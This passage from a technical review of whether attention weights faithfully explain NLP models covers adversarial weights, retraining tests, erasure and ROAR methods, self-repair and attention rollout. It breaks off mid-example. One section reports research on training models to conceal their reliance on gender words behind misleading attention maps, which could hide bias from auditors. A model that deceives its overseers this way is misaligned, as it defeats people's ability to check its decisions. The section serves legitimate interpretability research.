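The three best methods were attention, Layer Gradient × Activation, and Value Zeroing, which perturbs the model and measures the change. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and other gradient methods helped less, and less consistently.

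The design probably favours attention, because the student receives every map through its attention mechanism, and attention weights are already in the form that mechanism uses. A faithful map in another form might help less because the student can't use it. Nourbakhsh and colleagues provide evidence for this. They trained another transformer to reproduce each kind of map from the source and target texts, and attention maps were the easiest to reproduce. How well it reproduced a map's highest scores correlated very strongly with how much that map helped the student. The test may therefore measure how well a map suits a transformer more than how accurately it describes the teacher.

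The main experiments also leaked information to the student, because they computed the maps from the correct translation it had to produce. Injecting the maps worked better in the student's encoder, which normally has no access to that translation, so the maps may have helped partly by revealing something about it. Nourbakhsh and colleagues describe the setting as an oracle and interpret the translation scores only as a comparison between methods, but one method's maps could reveal more than another's.

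Two methods that don't simply report attention weights also succeeded, which suggests that the injection route isn't the whole explanation. A fairer comparison would also deliver the maps another way, such as through extra input features, and check whether attention kept its ranking. Even then, a map could help a student by providing generally useful information without being faithful to the teacher.

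### Shuffled and adversarial weights

In their second experiment, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights. In the simpler version, they kept a text's representations fixed, shuffled its weights among the positions 100 times, and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts the change was small even though one position had held a large weight. For the review containing "what a waste of time", the median change in probability was 0.006.

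They also searched deliberately for adversarial weights, as different as possible from the original ones, that left the output almost unchanged. For one alternative set of weights $\tilde{\alpha}$, the problem is

$$\max_{\tilde{\alpha}}\ \mathrm{JS}(\tilde{\alpha},\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(p(\tilde{\alpha}),\,p(\alpha)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. The search often found weights close to the maximum divergence of 0.69. In the "waste of time" review, the adversarial weights emphasised "was" instead of "waste" and the probability stayed at 0.01. The clearest exception was the notes that the model labelled as showing diabetes. A few words are strong signs of the disease, so moving weight away from them changed the output.

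A small case shows why such weights are easy to find. Suppose an attention layer adds up three values, 0, 1 and 2, and the last layer sees only the total:

| Weights | Weighted sum | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 1 | 0, 0.6, 0.4 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 1 | 0, 0.2, 0.8 |

The output is the same, but the second item contributes most under the first set of weights and the third item contributes most under the second set. We can go further. Weights of 0, 1 and 0 also give a sum of 1, as do 0.5, 0 and 0.5, and those two sets have the maximum divergence. (The softmax can't produce exact zeros, but it can come as close as we like.)

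A two-class model with a linear last layer is in a similar position, because its decision depends on one number, the weighted average of the pushes. If the $n$ weights must sum to 1 and preserve that average, they can still change in $n-2$ independent directions, or 177 for a review of 179 words. Wiegreffe and Pinter make the same point about binary classifiers and add that Jain and Wallace's search could use this freedom separately for every text.

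The tolerance is even looser when a model is confident. A fall in probability from 0.998 to 0.988 is within the limit of 0.01, but it lowers the log-odds from about 6.2 to 4.4.

### What a second set of weights proves

When two sets of weights give the same output, we can't tell from the output alone which set the model used. Jain and Wallace are therefore right that it is a mistake to present a heat map as the only account consistent with the prediction.

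Finding other weights that give the same output doesn't show that the original weights played no part. In the small case, if the model computed the sum with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, then the second item contributed 0.6, even though other weights also give 1. Some weights would have changed the output. For example, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 would have given 0.3. An adversarial search looks only for changes that cancel out, so its success is little evidence of what an ordinary change would do.

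Random shuffles are more informative here because nobody chooses them so that the changes cancel out. If almost every shuffle leaves the output unchanged, how the weights were arranged hardly mattered for that text. This may be because the representations are nearly alike, which could happen when an encoder has spread information about the verdict over the whole text. In that case, no ranking of the representations would mean much, whether it came from attention or from a better method.

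### Testing weights by retraining

Wiegreffe and Pinter found Jain and Wallace's correlation experiments convincing but objected to the replacements. A trained model computes its weights with parameters that it learned together with everything else. Replacing the weights by hand breaks that connection and produces combinations the model itself might never produce. Their alternative, also from 2019, was to train models under different restrictions. They used recurrent classifiers and, as a diagnostic, word-only models that process each word without its neighbours and combine the results using weights supplied from outside. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms:

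| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST reviews | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-only, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-only, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-only, frozen weights from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
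| Word-only, frozen weights from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The second row comes from models that had to weight every position equally throughout training. They scored only 0.009 lower on SST, and 0.004 and 0.008 lower on two news datasets that the table omits. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that tasks which hardly need attention can't be used to test whether attention explains anything, so they dropped the news datasets. This is a sensible way to filter tasks, but a model may still rely on attention for a task that another model can learn with uniform weights.

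The frozen weights give the best evidence in attention's favour. On all four datasets, a word-only model performed better with frozen weights from the recurrent model than with weights it learned itself. Since the word-only model cannot use context, the frozen weights must have picked out positions whose words were useful on their own. However, the recurrent model had processed the whole text when it computed the weights, so they may have passed on some information from context as well as the importance of each word.

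The last row uses weights from whole models that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained as adversaries. Each adversary had to reproduce an ordinary model's outputs on every training text while keeping its attention weights as far as possible from that model's. The loss for each text was

$$\mathrm{TVD}(p_a, p_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversary, $b$ is the ordinary model, KL is another measure of difference between distributions, and a larger $\lambda$ puts more pressure on the weights to differ. Such models exist. On IMDb, one adversary's weights had an average JS divergence of 0.405 from the original weights, its probabilities differed by only 0.014 on average, and its F1 score was 0.906. More extreme adversaries paid a price, which varied by dataset. At nearly the maximum divergence, the F1 score fell to 0.885 on IMDb and 0.643 on Diabetes. Searching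 text by text had therefore exaggerated how freely a real model could vary its weights.

Differences in attention weights between models also need a baseline. Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the ordinary model from eight random starting points and compared the resulting weights. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST, but they varied considerably between runs for texts labelled negative for diabetes. A large divergence between an adversarial model and the original is therefore less remarkable for those texts.

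Adversarial weights were mostly poor guides for the word-only model, and on SST and IMDb they were worse than uniform weights. Anaemia was an exception, perhaps because the adversary's weights stayed closer to the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about words that adversaries do not. But the adversaries' weights may still describe the adversaries accurately. An adversary can learn to store its prediction in its representation of "was" and attend to it there. Its weights would then rank its own representations correctly, but would be useless to a model that sees only the word "was".

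### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to put little attention on chosen words while still relying on them. One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, where gender words such as "she" and "Mr" helped predict the answer. In a recurrent model trained normally, these words received 50.3% of the attention. Training the model to put little attention on them reduced their share to less than 0.1%, and accuracy stayed at 96.4%. A model trained without any gender information reached only 93.3%, so the manipulated model must still have been using that information.

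A second task showed the dependence more clearly. The team labelled biographies as male or female solely by their pronouns, and a recurrent model without access to the pronouns reached 63.3% accuracy. The manipulated model gave the pronouns almost no attention and still reached 100%. Manipulation sometimes lowered accuracy. On film reviews padded with irrelevant sentences, a recurrent model's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61%, though BERT's stayed above 90%.

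To find out how this was possible, Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining attention on the pronouns to zero. The recurrent model still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly, because its encoder had passed the information to other positions. Its weights were misleading as a ranking of words, but they may have been a good ranking of the representations.

A model without an encoder had no such route, and its accuracy fell to about 50%. It had learned much longer vectors for the pronouns, which compensated for their tiny weights, so the weights were misleading even as a ranking of the representations by importance.

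Three graduate students then judged biographies highlighted according to the attention weights. With ordinary attention, they thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the manipulated weights, they thought it had influenced none, and they rated the highlights almost as trustworthy (2.67 out of 4, compared with 3.00). Three people are a small sample, and ordinary models aren't trained to hide anything. But a developer could train a model this way to hide bias from a regulator who relied on attention maps to check for it.

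### Longer texts than the head can distinguish

Jain and Wallace's alternatives change the output slightly. Brunner and colleagues proved in 2019 that a transformer head can have alternatives that change nothing at all. Let $t_j$ be the vector that position $j$ supplies to a head's weighted sum, and let $d_v$ be the length of the head's value vectors. For the sum to stay the same, a change $\delta_j$ in the weights must satisfy

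$$\sum_j \delta_j\, t_j = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j \delta_j = 0$$

The first condition amounts to at most $d_v$ equations, and the second, which keeps the total weight at 1, adds one more. A text with more than $d_v + 1$ tokens has more unknowns than equations, so a non-zero solution exists. Every softmax weight is positive, so we can scale the solution down until adding it to the weights makes none of them negative. The head's output stays exactly the same, and so does everything the model computes from it.

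In the small case, $d_v$ is 1 and there are three items, one more than the two equations can determine. Adding (0.2, -0.4, 0.2) to the first set of weights gives the second. With only two items, valued 0 and 2, the only weights that give an output of 1 are 0.5 and 0.5. BERT's heads have value vectors of length 64, so the proof guarantees alternative weights for inputs of 66 tokens or more.

### Removing the part that cancels out

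Brunner and colleagues also proposed a remedy called effective attention. They split a head's weights into a part that has no effect on the sum and a part at right angles to it, and keep only the second. For the values 0, 1 and 2, this gives

$$\frac{1}{0^2+1^2+2^2}\,(0,\,1,\,2) = (0,\ 0.2,\ 0.4)$$

for both sets of weights, since both produce an output of 1. These numbers need not sum to 1, and in other cases some are negative.

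In BERT, effective and raw attention were identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens and diverged as texts got longer. In the middle layers, raw attention peaked at the special token that separates two texts, but effective attention did not. This makes sense if the token is an attention sink, with a value vector close to zero.

Effective attention is useful for finding weights that have no effect, but it isn't a corrected record of what the model did. If the actual weights were 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, the second item would contribute 0.98 of the total of 1, and the third would contribute 0.02. Effective attention would still be (0, 0.2, 0.4), which ranks the third item first. It depends only on the vectors and their weighted sum, so it can't distinguish between sets of weights that produce the same sum. We can read the actual weights directly from the model, so we don't have to infer them from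 the output.

### Limits set by the keys and queries

Brunner and colleagues' proof allows any positive weights that sum to 1, but an attention head has to compute its weights from queries and keys. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) point out in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that this requirement rules out many alternative weights.

Suppose that in the small case the query $q$ and each item's key are single numbers, so item $j$'s score is $q$ times its key. If the keys are 0, 1 and 0, a query of 1.10 gives weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and a query of -0.69 gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, so the head can produce both sets. If the keys are 0, 1 and 2, it can produce neither. Only a query of 0 then gives an output of 1, and it makes all three weights equal, so an output of 1 does identify the weights.

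For a whole text, the scores form a table with a row for each query and a column for each key. If the keys have length $d_k$, the table's rank (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most $d_k$. Bhardwaj and colleagues took IMDB reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and built 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each, using Brunner and colleagues' method. Every alternative required a table with a rank equal to the number of tokens. Their head had keys of length 64, so it could not have produced any of them.

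Bhardwaj and colleagues still conclude that weights are not always unique. They generated the alternatives at random, so they were unlikely to find the special ones that a head could produce. The alternatives also changed the weights at every position, but their classifier uses only the first token's output. Changing only that token's weights would alter one row of the table and raise the table's rank by at most one, so the limit on rank would rule out far fewer alternatives.

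They also redesigned the layer to make its weights unique for longer texts. With 512-dimensional value vectors, the weights were unique for IMDB reviews of up to about 380 tokens. Accuracy did not fall, and with 64-dimensional keys it rose from 80.3% to 87.7%, perhaps because the new design has more parameters. When the weights are unique, only one heat-map can produce a given head output, but that heat-map is no easier to interpret. In Pruthi and colleagues' model without an encoder, a pronoun with a tiny weight and a vector of very large magnitude could decide the class even if its weight were unique.

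## What erasure tests confuse: unfamiliar inputs and backup information

An erasure test treats a change in the output as a sign that the erased item was important. But the output may change only because the erasure put the model in a state unlike any that occurred in training. The output may also stay the same even though the model used the item, because the same information was available elsewhere.

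### A sum the last layer never received

Suppose a classifier has one attention layer and represents each position with two numbers. After training, the layer puts 0.98 of its weight on a comma whose representation, (2, 0), encodes the verdict. The other positions share the remaining 0.02, and their average representation is (0, -1). The last layer computes the log-odds of "negative" as the first number in the attention output plus $v$ times the second. That second number stays close to zero, so training barely constrains $v$. One training run might end with $v = 5$ and another with $v = -5$.

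| | Log-odds before erasure | Probability of "negative" | Log-odds after erasing the comma | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v = 5$ | 1.86 | 0.87 | -5 | 0.01 |
| $v = -5$ | 2.06 | 0.89 | 5 | 0.99 |

The comma contributes 1.96 to the log-odds in both models. Erasing it flips one model's decision and makes the other more confident, and both results depend on a value that training barely constrained. Renormalising the weights doesn't help, because the last layer has never received a sum over only the remaining positions.

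The example is extreme. As shown earlier for single erasures, removing an item shifts the sum in proportion to the item's weight, so erasing an item with a weight of 0.02 usually leaves the sum close to a familiar one. The risk of an unfamiliar sum is greatest for the items that attention ranks highest.

### What an unfamiliar input measures

Removing words from the input raises the same problem. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) argues that when a model performs worse after a removal, we can't tell whether the cause is lost information or unfamiliar input.

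Hase, Xie and Bansal think this argument needs strengthening. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), they point out that the cause of the drop is unambiguous for one trained model, because the experimenter replaced some words and the output changed. For the altered texts to have been familiar, the model would have needed different training data, which would have made it a different model.

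Their own objection is that the scores mislead people. Readers expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned about a word from its data. But when an input is unfamiliar, the model's output, and therefore the score, also depends on the random values the model started from and on settings its designer chose for other reasons. They call this mismatch social misalignment, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg.

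A BERT model that classifies single words as positive or negative illustrates the problem with unfamiliar inputs. To measure a word's importance, we replace it with BERT's mask token, a placeholder for a missing word, and see how much the predicted probability drops. Every altered input is therefore the mask alone, which never appeared in the classifier's training data. Suppose two such classifiers give "wonderful" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask 0.90 and the other gives it 0.10. The importance of "wonderful" is 0.05 in the first model and 0.85 in the second, though both learned the same thing about the word.

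How the experimenter removes words therefore matters. In 2021, Hase and colleagues randomly removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words from texts given to BERT and RoBERTa, a closely related transformer. They compared five ways of removing the same words, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the method. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the words with the mask token or prevented the model from attending to them. On film reviews, replacing the word vectors with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the mask token did.

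Filling each gap with likely words and averaging the outputs was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. Sarpong and Commey explain that replacing a feature with a fixed value shows what the model does without that feature, while averaging over likely values shows what it does on average given everything else. The two are the same only when features are independent, and words depend on each other. Filling gaps with likely words therefore avoids unfamiliar inputs but restores the erased information. If we remove "Francisco" from "San Francisco", a language model will nearly always put it back, so the output will hardly change however much the classifier relied on the word.

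Hase and colleagues recommend showing the model incomplete texts during training. Each text appears twice in its batch with the same label, once in full and once with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words. This lowered accuracy on full texts by 0.7 points on average over six datasets and raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points. It also almost eliminated the differences between ways of removing words.

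The scores of explanation methods changed too. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage, removing LIME's top-ranked words lowered confidence by an average of 52.0 points in ordinary BERT models but only 36.3 in the specially trained ones. Hase and colleagues attribute such differences to the unfamiliar inputs. That is probably part of the explanation, but a model trained on incomplete texts may also have learned to make better use of the remaining evidence.

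### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues' own remedy is to train a new model on the altered inputs. They call it ROAR, for "remove and retrain", and developed it for image classifiers:

1. Use the original model to rank the pixels of every image in the training and test sets by importance.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10% of each image's pixels with an average colour. Make further versions of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
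3. Train new models from scratch on each altered training set, and measure their accuracy on the matching test set.
4. Compare the result with the accuracy after removing the same share of pixels at random.

A good ranking should make accuracy fall faster than random removal does. Hooker and colleagues trained five models for each version because retraining gives slightly different results each time.

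The random baseline shows how much retraining matters. A model trained on complete ImageNet photographs was 76.68% accurate. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels reduced accuracy to 0.5% without retraining, but only to 63.53% with it. Most of the drop without retraining therefore did not come from a lack of usable information in the images. By this test, three common methods, including gradients and Integrated Gradients, were at best about as good as a random ranking. Two methods that combine the squares or the variance of many noisy gradient estimates did much better.

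One experiment used an artificial dataset in which only four of 16 features were informative, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. Without retraining, the model's accuracy fell quickly as useless features were removed, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all twelve useless features had been removed.

ROAR's drawback is that the retrained model is not the model being explained. Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. This is plausible on average, but the original model might have ignored some of the most informative words in a text. A ranking that put those words first would do well in ROAR even though it misrepresented what the original model used.

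The positions of the missing pixels can also give the retrained model extra cues, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found that altering a finished importance map, without using the model or the data, could often improve its ROAR score. Such processing cannot add information about the model, so a better score does not by itself mean a more informative map. They trace the effect to ROAR's bias towards blurry maps. One likely reason for this bias is that a network can fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a whole missing patch.

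### Evidence that appears twice

Backup information has the opposite effect, making erasure understate how much the model used an item. In the earlier example with attention weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the first two items each contributed 0.9 to the total log-odds, but erasing one lowered the total only from 1.7 to 1.45. The model used both items heavily but could do almost as well with one.

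ROAR has the same difficulty with repeated evidence, as Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) show in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. One of their examples is "The movie is great. I really liked it." A model may decide from "great" alone, so a faithful ranking would put "great" first and give "liked" little importance. After we mask "great" and retrain, the new model can learn to use "liked" and its accuracy stays high, which makes the faithful ranking look no better than a random one.

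Their solution, Recursive ROAR, recomputes the ranking after each removal. We mask the top 10% of words, retrain, and use the new model to rank the remaining words. A faithful method should now rank "liked" highly, and the next round masks it along with the words already masked. Hooker and colleagues' artificial dataset has four informative features that can stand in for one another. On this dataset, with features ranked by a linear model's weights, Recursive ROAR matched the correct order of removal, but ordinary ROAR did not.

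Removing 10% of the tokens at a time can still leave redundant words in place. On health records from the Diabetes dataset, masking about 51 tokens at once by their Integrated Gradients scores left RoBERTa's F1 score at 65%. Masking ten tokens, one per round, lowered it to 55%.

To summarise a whole curve in one number, Madsen and colleagues take the area between the results for random masking and the results for the method, and divide it by the area between random masking and masking everything:

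$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{area}(\text{random} - \text{method})}{\text{area}(\text{random} - \text{fully masked})}$$

Suppose accuracy is 90%, 80% and 50% when 0%, 50% and 100% of the words are masked at random, and 90%, 60% and 50% when a method chooses which words to mask. The area between the two accuracy curves is 10, and the area between the random-masking curve and the 50% line is 25, so the score is 10/25, or 40%. A score of zero or below means the method did no better than random masking.

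These are their 2021 results, in per cent, for a recurrent classifier with attention (BiLSTM) and for RoBERTa. "Input × gradient" multiplies each word's gradient by its input value, and IG stands for Integrated Gradients.

| Dataset | BiLSTM: attention | BiLSTM: gradient | BiLSTM: input × gradient | BiLSTM: IG | RoBERTa: gradient | RoBERTa: input × gradient | RoBERTa: IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
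| Anaemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 8.8 | 12.5 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | -10.7 | -13.9 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| bAbI, one fact | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 52.1 | 48.2 |
| bAbI, two facts | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 | 57.8 | 48.1 | 42.0 |
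| bAbI, three facts | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 | 34.0 | 22.4 | -27.9 |

Attention has the highest score on five of the eight datasets. The uncertainty is often too large to separate the best methods, but attention is clearly ahead on SNLI and clearly behind on SST. Madsen and colleagues did not score attention for RoBERTa because there is no agreed way to turn the weights of its many heads into one ranking. They conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so no method can be recommended in general.

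Jain and Wallace found that attention agreed poorly with gradients on these same datasets and with the same kind of recurrent model. The results don't contradict each other. Recursive ROAR shows that attention often finds words that new models need to do the task. But it uses a succession of models to find those words, so it can't establish whether one model's heat-map correctly explains one of its decisions.

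The masks can also reveal the answer. Madsen and colleagues compute each ranking for the correct label, so if "bad" is strong evidence of a negative review, they mask it in negative reviews. Any "bad" that remains then suggests a positive review, and the retrained model can learn this. Accuracy may even rise as more words are masked, as it did slightly for RoBERTa on the bAbI task with three facts. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leak can only make a method look less faithful than it is.

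### Layers that compensate

Even when the evidence appears only once in a text, a model may compensate for its removal during the computation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied language models recalling facts. When they ablated one attention layer (removed its contribution), another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and would have trained them to compensate.

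They also found that late feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately, lower the score of the most likely next word. This could hide part of an attention layer's contribution. If an attention layer adds 3 to a word's score and a later layer cancels a third of that increase, removing the attention layer changes the final score by only 2.

Some compensation is purely arithmetic, because transformers rescale a representation to a standard size before turning it into word scores. Suppose two components each add 3 in the direction of the correct word, and the rest of the representation adds 4 at right angles to it. After rescaling to length 1, the part in the correct direction is $6/\sqrt{36+16} = 0.83$. Without one of the components, it is $3/\sqrt{9+16} = 0.60$. Erasing that component removes half of the support for the correct word but lowers the score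 by only 28%. Renormalising attention weights has a similar effect, because it enlarges the weights that remain.

Later work on this behaviour, known as self-repair, includes *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026). Because of self-repair, a small effect from erasing a component of a deep model is weak evidence that the model didn't use it. Serrano and Smith's tests avoid compensation by later layers because only the classifiers' last layer comes after the attention layer they erase from, but repeated evidence in the input can still affect their results.

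### Training a model to expect gaps

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) found a way to recompute rankings without retraining the model each time. They fine-tune RoBERTa to classify texts with any share of the words masked. Such models usually learn to fill in masked words during initial training with only about 12% or 15% of a text masked, and they may forget the mask token when fine-tuned for another task. Madsen et al. leave half of each fine-tuning batch unmasked. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the words at random.

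The test then works like Recursive ROAR, but with one model throughout. We mask the top-ranked words, compute the ranking again, mask more words, and compare the results with those from random masking. The model we test is also the one that makes the decisions, provided its developer is willing to use a model trained this way. This approach doesn't help with an existing model that had ordinary fine-tuning.

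Training a model on randomly masked texts doesn't guarantee that every other mask will be familiar to it. Masking by importance might remove all the adjectives and only the adjectives, for example. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar therefore record the model's intermediate values on randomly masked texts, then check whether the values on texts masked by importance would be improbable among them. This check can detect an unfamiliar input but cannot prove that an input is familiar.

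They tested nine importance measures on 16 datasets. Measures that mask words became consistently more faithful with the new fine-tuning, and generally did better than gradient-based measures. This is partly because the test also masks words, which gives these measures the same sort of advantage LIME has on comprehensiveness. But they now measure the effect of a missing word on a model that has learned what a mask means, which is an improvement regardless of which test is used.

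Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make this kind of training part of the definition of faithfulness. They define it relative to a model, a set of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$, with two conditions. "Agreement" requires the importance scores to predict the effects of the interventions. If $\ell_y$ is the model's raw score for output $y$, $\Delta\ell_y$ its actual change and $\hat{\Delta}\ell_y$ the predicted change, then

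$$|\Delta\ell_y - \hat{\Delta}\ell_y| \le \xi$$

"Validity" requires training to support the interventions, meaning that the model must have trained on the altered states or had its training adjusted to cover them. It applies this requirement to Steerling-8B, a language model that learns by reconstructing masked text, so a mask in place of a word is familiar to the model from the start.

The agreement condition can also expose backup information if the interventions include removing items together. In the earlier example, where either of two words was enough, deleting one word at a time gave both words a score of zero. The sum of these scores predicts no change when both words are removed, but the output falls by 1. An attention ranking can't meet the condition without a further rule, because a weight alone doesn't predict the size of any change.

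The validity condition would rule out most erasures on ordinary classifiers as evidence for or against an explanation. That seems too strict when the altered state is very close to one the model computed itself. But the condition is useful for large erasures, where researchers usually assume without checking that the model's response is meaningful.

### Removing the same amount for every method

Two methods can also get different scores because one test removes more of the text than the other. This affects the soft measures introduced by Zhao and Aletras, which keep or remove information according to each word's importance score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examine a version for language models. It keeps word $i$'s vector with probability $s_i$, its importance score, and otherwise replaces it with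 zeros. Let $D_{\text{keep}}$ be the resulting change in the distribution over next words, $D_{\text{remove}}$ the change when the keeping probability is $1 - s_i$ instead, and $D_0$ the change when every vector is zero:

$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\, D_0 - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0}, \qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}$$

Higher is better for both. They measure each change with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common:

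$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_k \left(\sqrt{p_k}-\sqrt{q_k}\right)^2}$$

A method that assigns high scores overall keeps more words, which can raise its sufficiency without improving its ranking of the words. On IMDb reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, a random method kept 80 words on average and attention kept 17. The random method's sufficiency was 0.132, compared with 0.052 for attention.

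Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen for each text so that the average equals a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of words. Suppose one method gives three words scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04, and another gives them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The first keeps 1.1 words on average and the second keeps 1.6, although the second method's scores are the square roots of the first's. With a target of 0.53, $\alpha$ is 0.5 for the first method and 1 for the second, and both get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

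With this correction, last-layer attention beat the random method on sufficiency in both smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Its averages over five datasets were 0.493 against 0.427 in one model and 0.461 against 0.365 in the other. On comprehensiveness, it scored about the same as random, with 0.768 against 0.779 and 0.507 against 0.499. In the larger Llama-3.1-70B, attention had the best average sufficiency of the eight methods tested, 0.619. Most methods beat random only when the target was above about 0.5, so none was good at finding a very small set of words that would preserve the output.

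Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines attention with gradients, had the best average comprehensiveness in all three models. In one of the smaller models, it led only because of its BoolQ score of 2.398. On the other four datasets, it averaged 0.55, compared with 0.57 for attention. A score above 1 means removing some of the words changed the output more than replacing every word vector with zeros did. The BoolQ scores suggest that partly zeroed texts can put a model in unusual states, and Huang and Chan acknowledge that controlling the amount of information doesn't make the altered inputs natural.

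They also ran a version that keeps the attention weights from the original text but changes the word vectors. This prevents attention from shifting to backup information after a removal, though later feed-forward layers can still compensate. However, it makes the problem of unfamiliar inputs worse, because it combines the weights from one text with the contents of another, which the model would never do by itself.

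### From words to representations

ROAR and Recursive ROAR apply only to input words or pixels. We can mask the same word in a dataset and train another model, but its encoder will compute new representations and may store the verdict in a different one. One could keep the encoder fixed, delete the top-ranked representations from its output, and retrain only the attention layer and the last layer. The representations would then stay the same, but retraining would still replace the attention layer being tested.

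Recomputing the ranking after each removal doesn't change the order of the remaining final-layer attention weights, because renormalising scales them all equally. A backup copy of the evidence that ranked below the other remaining inputs will still rank below them after the first copy is removed. A gradient ranking can change, because the gradient depends on the model's current output. For classifiers with a linear last layer, finding the smallest set of representations whose removal flips the decision deals with repeated evidence more directly.

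Madsen, Reddy and Chandar's masked fine-tuning also masks words. Hase and colleagues' option of blocking attention to removed words is closer to intervening on representations, but it blocks that attention in every layer, so the word's information never reaches other positions. A developer could instead train a classifier to cope with missing representations by dropping random ones at the attention layer and renormalising the weights. Serrano and Smith's erasures would then resemble the inputs the last layer was trained on.

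Huang and Chan's correction requires only a list of scores and items to remove, so it would work for representations too. The correction is particularly important for attention weights because they sum to 1. If we used them directly as probabilities of keeping each item, we would keep one item on average, regardless of the text's length.

The 2026 definition explicitly covers changes to representations. A change is valid if it keeps each edited value within the range observed in the model or uses values sampled during training. This rules out some strange states but not all, because each value can be within its usual range while the combination is new. Activation patching carries less of this risk because it replaces the representation with a whole one that the model computed for another text.

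## Tracing and swapping information between layers

We could apply labels on input words to representations if we knew where the encoder sent each word's information. Some researchers calculate this by tracing the contents of each representation back to the input words. Others intervene in the model by swapping representations or blocking attention between positions. Calculation takes less compute, but it relies on assumptions about how layers combine information.

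### Multiplying attention weights layer by layer

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced the simplest calculation, attention rollout. It treats an attention weight as the proportion of one position's information that passes to another. For layer $l$, let $A^{(l)}$ be the table of attention weights averaged over all heads, with a row for each receiving position and a column for each source. The residual connection also carries each position's own representation forward. Rollout therefore averages $A^{(l)}$ with the identity matrix $I$, in which every position keeps what it had, and multiplies the results for all $L$ layers:

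$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = 0.5\,A^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)}\cdots\hat{A}^{(2)}\hat{A}^{(1)}$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ estimates how much of position $i$'s final representation comes from input word $j$.

Suppose a two-layer model reads only "terrible" and the comma after it, and classifies the text from the comma's final representation. These are its attention weights:

| Receiving position | Layer 1, from "terrible" | Layer 1, from the comma | Layer 2, from "terrible" | Layer 2, from the comma |
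|---|---|---|---|---|
| "terrible" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Comma | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

After averaging each table with the identity matrix, we get

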